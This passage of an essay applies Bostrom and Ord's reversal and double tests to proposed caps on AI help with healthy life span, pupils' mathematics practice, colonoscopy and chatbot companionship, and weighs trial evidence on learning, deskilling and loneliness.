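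Hoping needs no operation and takes nothing from anyone, so we can remove all these complications by asking what she should hope for. Suppose nobody can undo the therapy or affect the infection, and the infection's only effect is to shorten healthy life. Should she hope that it dies out? If she does, she evidently thinks it better for people to have 80 healthy years than 70. A defender who thinks 80 is worse has to hope the infection stays, and I doubt many people could bring themselves to do that.

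Her hope doesn't settle whether an AI may give people the therapy. Treating them without their consent might still be wrong, and the therapy might be too risky. But she can no longer defend the cap by saying that 80 healthy years would be worse than 70.

Nordmann would probably not accept this framing. He concedes that his charge of a false choice doesn't apply straightforwardly to the double test, but he thinks this version shows even more clearly that Bostrom and Ord fail to understand ethical views based on neither consequences nor duties. He also distinguishes between using technology because we know we are vulnerable and using it in the hope of being freed from human limits. In an epidemic, the therapy is a remedy for vulnerable people, but the same dose given to a healthy population could express a wish to escape those limits.

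This would explain how someone could answer the two questions differently without status quo bias. It is less useful to someone who wants a cap of 72. She would let an AI add two years to the lives of uninfected people, so she already accepts help beyond repairing a loss. She needs to explain why adding ten years would express a wish to escape human limits if adding two doesn't.

### A series of infections

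Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of poisonings. After each one, people take a therapy to restore their intelligence, and when the poison disappears, their intelligence rises above its earlier level. By the end, it is far higher than today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should ever refuse the therapy, or keep the poison in the water to prevent the rise.

In the healthy-life version, each infection takes ten years off average healthy life, each new therapy restores them, and the average climbs from 70 to 80, then 90, then 100. A defender of the 72-year cap who would let all this happen has abandoned her cap. If she would step in only when the average was about to pass 100, her real limit is closer to 100, and a critic can ask why she chose that number.

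Someone who objects to the therapy because it is dangerous can answer Bostrom and Ord's question exactly. If she counts the danger as a loss of 0.14, she uses the first therapy. The second infection would cut the average from 80 to 70, and preventing that is worth only 0.134, so she refuses the second therapy and waits for the infection to pass. If each therapy were half as dangerous, she would continue until the average reached 150 years. In that case she would also have accepted the first therapy without an infection, since the gain of 0.134 is well above the loss of 0.07.

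The series doesn't show that going from 70 to 150 in one step would be just as good. People who got there through eight infections would have had time after each one to change their pensions, careers and customs. A defender who worries about sudden change could therefore accept every step and still reject the single jump, but she would then be defending a limit on the speed of change.

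## Three worked cases: healthy life span, learning and emotional support

Nobody has yet lived thirty extra healthy years, so we have to judge a cap on healthy life span mostly by argument. Researchers have run experiments on people who use AI for schoolwork and on people who spend time with chatbots, so we can also use evidence to judge caps on those uses.

### Healthy life span

The cap forbids AI to raise average life expectancy above 76. The baseline stays fixed at today's world average of 73. We assume the treatment is safe and reaches everybody.

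The best-known doubts about longer lives come from the US President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the White House in the early 2000s. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council worried that people who felt they had endless time would put off what mattered to them and lose interest in having children. Older people might also keep their positions for decades while younger ones waited. Despite these serious reservations, the Council accepted that extra time could be a blessing, for instance by giving people a second chance at things they cared about.

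The Council then came close to asking the reverse question. If too long a life might be worth less, it wrote, "one might wonder whether we have already gone too far in increasing longevity". It answered that it didn't consider the present average ideal, but wouldn't favour shortening lives even if that were possible. Bostrom and Ord regret that it dropped the subject soon afterwards. According to Reason's *You Shouldn't Live So Long*, Council member Michael Sandel was blunter. He asked his colleagues whether 78 years, then the American average, was just about right for human virtue, and whether they would have reason to wish for shorter lives if virtue had flourished more when the average was 48.

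The Council had a partial answer. American life expectancy rose during the twentieth century, but the maximum life span hardly changed. Medicine had helped more people complete a life of familiar length, whereas slowing ageing would change that length. Bostrom and Ord reply that the test applies equally well to the maximum. If the Council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum would be worse, it must explain why the present one is best.

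Someone who worries only about raising the maximum life span has no reason to cap the average at 76. By preventing early deaths, an AI could raise the average well past 76 without anyone outliving the oldest people on record. The longest-lived populations already average about 85.

The Council's most specific reason for valuing the present pattern of life is that people commonly live long enough to know their grandchildren, but not so long that most families include descendants too remote to feel related. This is a proper symmetry-breaking reason, because much shorter lives would separate people from their grandchildren and much longer ones might weaken family ties. But it supports a limit higher than 76. If each generation has children at 30, a woman becomes a grandmother at 60, a great-grandmother at 90 and a great-great-grandmother at 120. Her family ties might give her a reason not to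 live past some age between 90 and 120.

The argument from urgency has the same weakness. A 40-year-old who expects to die at 76 has 36 years left. Living to 77 instead would add less than 3 per cent to that, which is unlikely to make her idle. Living to 103 would add 75 per cent, so urgency might be a reason to refuse thirty extra years, but it is barely a reason to refuse a fourth year. Urgency alone would also favour shorter lives, so the defender has to weigh it against what people need time to finish.

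The best reason for stopping a few years above the average is medical caution. If doctors have followed patients only long enough to know that three added years are safe, they have good reason to wait before offering a fourth. They should not stop at two, since they already know the third is safe. However, caution is a reason to stop only if we no longer assume that more help would be safe. It justifies testing the treatment in stages, as in ordinary drug regulation, rather than a cap in the sense used here.

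The double test works as it did for the infection, and a defender of the 76-year cap would again have to hope that the infection lasted. The Council's refusal to shorten lives raises another problem. Suppose the infection had passed and the therapy had left the average at 83. If the Council's members would protect that average then but oppose reaching it now, their judgment seems to depend on what is normal at the time. They could avoid this conclusion by objecting only to therapies that raise the maximum, but the 76-year cap rules out all gains.

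A permanent cap at 76 therefore fails the test fairly clearly, because none of the reasons supports stopping there and many people already live in countries with a higher average. The case against a limit of 120 or 150 years is much weaker, because no society has had lives that long and the Council's worries about generations might turn out to be right.

### Learning and skilled work

Suppose a school lets pupils use a chatbot for a quarter of their mathematics practice. The parameter is the share of practice done with AI, and the baseline is practice without it. The relevant outcome is how well pupils later do on their own. Some schools already have stricter limits. New York City bans younger pupils from using generative AI and restricts high-school pupils' access, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

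Raising the share could plausibly do harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils one of two GPT-4 chatbots, or no AI, while they practised mathematics. One chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints without revealing the answer. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment took place at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. After practising, all the pupils took a test without AI. The table sets the scores of pupils who practised without AI at 100.

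| Help during practice | Practice score | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The safeguards in the hint-giving version prevented most of the harm. Pupils with that version did very well during practice, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the later test than pupils who had worked alone.

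Both groups could use AI throughout the same sessions, so the difference between them came from the kind of help. Pupils who got hints solved far more practice problems, so by that measure they received more help, even though a hint might seem like less help than an answer. A school that wants to cap "the amount of help" first has to decide whether it means minutes, answers or improvement.

The experiment also compared no AI with free access, so it doesn't show whether using AI for a quarter of practice is better than using it for half. The closest evidence on how much AI to allow comes from an experiment that gave Brazilian middle-school pupils four levels of access to AI for a creative task. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* reports that pupils who relied more heavily on AI did worse on a second task, without AI, than pupils who had never had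 it. This is some evidence for a limit, but if pupils chose how much to rely on the AI, those who found the work hardest may have relied on it most.

Lowering the share to zero could also do harm. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 52 studies that could test cause and effect. They found that AI was more likely to help students who used it to understand material than students who had it produce their work, although neither use consistently improved learning. In one trial they describe, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with or without AI. Those with AI knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly asked for draft essays. Because the students chose how to use the AI, this last comparison does not prove that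 the kind of use made the difference.

Whether AI help improves learning depends on more than whether it gives hints or answers. Walker and colleagues report that in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. The results may differ because the Turkish chatbot's hints drew on guidance from teachers, whereas the AI generated the hints in the American trial. In another study, an AI tutor helped pupils on practised material only when they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

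The evidence is still thin. Education Week notes that the reviewers chose their 52 studies from a collection of 1,686 papers, and that only 10 of the 52 took place in American schools. Many favourable summaries of the research are also unreliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes an audit of 14 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others) that had all concluded that AI improves learning. The auditor, Patrick O'Neill, found that every one failed basic standards. Some had included studies that did not use AI.

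Skilled workers may lose abilities as well as fail to gain them. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in 2021 and 2022. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI became routine, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a warning sign that needs confirmation, because a before-and-after comparison can reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

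A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. After the AI was removed, it was 36.3 per cent, which was not clearly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a real decline. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

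The best reason for a cap is that people need practice to acquire and keep a skill. This reason doesn't depend on how much AI people use now, and it can explain why too much AI is bad for a pupil who has to manage alone later. But it doesn't automatically favour a moderate amount. Sánchez describes two colonoscopy trials in which AI raised detection by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points while doctors were using it. Suppose AI raises the original Polish rate by 10 points to 38.4 per cent, but any regular use lowers the rate when doctors work without it to 22.4 per cent.

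| Share of examinations with AI | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| One fifth | 25.6% |
| Half | 30.4% |
| All | 38.4% |

With these figures, a cap of one fifth would be worse than either banning AI or using it every time, because doctors would lose skill without getting much help. If they instead lost skill in proportion to their use of AI, more use would always improve detection. Neither assumption makes an intermediate cap best for patients. A hospital would still need doctors who could cope when the system failed, so it might schedule regular examinations without AI. This would limit the amount of AI use, but the number of examinations without it should depend on how much practice doctors need.

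For the double test, imagine that a school loses several mathematics teachers and its pupils' exam results are about to fall. An AI tutor keeps the results steady. Years later the school has enough teachers again, and if it kept the tutor, results would rise above their old level. Few people would then remove the tutor, which is a reason to use one in a school that never lost a teacher. An answer-giving chatbot like the one in Turkey would probably fail at the first step, because it would make exam results worse.

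Loss of skill can also distort the double test. Suppose a hospital adopts AI during an emergency, its doctors' detection rate without AI falls from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the emergency ends. The hospital may be right to keep the AI, because removing it would leave patients worse off than before it arrived. That doesn't show the hospital should have adopted it without an emergency. In Bostrom and Ord's story, undoing the therapy takes people back to where they started, but withdrawing AI might not restore the doctors' skill. A fair version of the test would let them retrain before anyone compares keeping the AI with removing it.

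The evidence supports changing the kind of help AI gives more than it supports a general cap on the amount. There is moderately strong evidence that an unrestricted chatbot can harm learning when pupils use it to get answers, but much weaker evidence on which design is best. AI may be able to vary the kind of help itself. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, in which an AI chose when to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. People made more accurate decisions with the version built for accuracy than with an AI that always gave its recommendation and reasons. They had the AI available while deciding, so the results don't show what they could later do alone. Schools and hospitals should therefore keep some practice without AI wherever people will need the skill.

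### Emotional support

A company might limit each user to thirty minutes a day of talking to a chatbot for comfort or companionship. The baseline is having no such conversations, and the aim is for people to be less lonely months later, whether or not they enjoyed the chats.

To learn whether 15 or 45 minutes would be better, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different amounts of time. The main recent trials have instead compared AI with no AI, or one kind of chatbot with another.

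Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group met more people in person and became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 of a standard deviation. This effect is small, enough to make a person of average loneliness less lonely than about 54 per cent of her group. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people could use AI again, but mood and wider well-being showed no clear change. The survey at the end of the trial was missed by 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group, though a reanalysis that allowed for this uneven dropout gave similar results.

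This is some evidence for less AI use, but not for a limit on minutes. Heavier daily users gained no more from stopping than lighter ones, although people with older accounts gained more than those with newer ones. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the results may not apply to people who use it for comfort. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had replaced small requests to other people for help. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with coworkers.

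Trials of chatbots designed for company or support have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, Replika had made no overall difference to loneliness or human relationships after 21 days, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Walker and colleagues describe two trials with university students that had more favourable results. In one, 134 students either discussed personal dilemmas with an AI companion daily for two weeks or kept a journal, and the companion groups became more confident socially. In the other, a well-being app improved students' resilience and sense of connection over six weeks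 but had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Cutting all use to zero might therefore deprive some people of something useful.

In one trial, people did find moderately warm versions of a language model more engaging and likeable than the colder or warmer ones. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main part of the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

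However, attachment also peaked at moderate warmth, and four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A chatbot that people like and miss but that does them no good is not ideal, and if such attachment is harmful, moderate warmth might even be the worst level. The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that adjusted warmth to suit first impressions would be over-optimising an imperfect measure of what is good for its users. The study also varied the chatbot's warmth, not how long people talked to it, so its results cannot be used to decide where to set a time limit.

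*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that also focused on kinds of use. Researchers followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text or voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more drawn to it, tended to become more dependent.

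Studies without random assignment give more reason to worry about heavy use, but they can't establish cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, with a follow-up about a year later. Continued companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. But unhappy people may also turn to chatbots because they have little company, and only 37 per cent of the original group answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this loss, though no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a one-time survey in which frequent users of AI companions felt more attached to them. Greater attachment was associated with higher well-being but also with a less clear sense of self.

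A defender of the thirty-minute cap can still give a good reason to expect the benefit to peak at some amount of use. A chatbot may comfort someone who has nobody to talk to, but long conversations may take time from friends and family. Neither effect depends on how much people use chatbots now. But the best amount is probably different for a widower who is alone every evening than for a student in a busy shared house. The argument supports some limit for some people, but nobody has yet shown that the limit should be thirty minutes for everyone.

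The double test doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an epidemic keeps people at home, and an hour a day with a chatbot makes up for the company they lose. When they can meet again, many would have good reason to cut back, because the hour would now compete with seeing friends. The double test then gives no argument for an hour a day in normal times. If people prefer to keep the hour, that is only weak evidence that it is good for them. Over the month of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew sadder about ending conversations, even though the relationship-seeking versions were losing their appeal.

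The randomised trials don't settle whether the thirty-minute cap is justified, because they show neither a best middle level of use nor that more is always better. A direct test might assign people to 0, 15, 30 or 60 minutes a day for several months. It would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, using a single final measurement. Until somebody runs such a trial, a company could reasonably let users set their own limits and easily change or remove them.

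| Cap | Verdict | Firmness | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of 76 years | Fails as a permanent cap; testing in stages is reasonable | Fairly firm at 76, weak for limits of 120 years or more | Evidence that harm rises steeply after the third added year |
| AI for a quarter of mathematics practice | Change the kind of help and protect some practice without AI | Moderate on the harm from answer-giving chatbots, weak on the best design | Trials of the same chatbot in which a quarter gives better unaided results than either less or more |
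| Thirty minutes a day of AI company | Open | No firm verdict either way | Long trials of different amounts that find a peak near thirty minutes, or find none |
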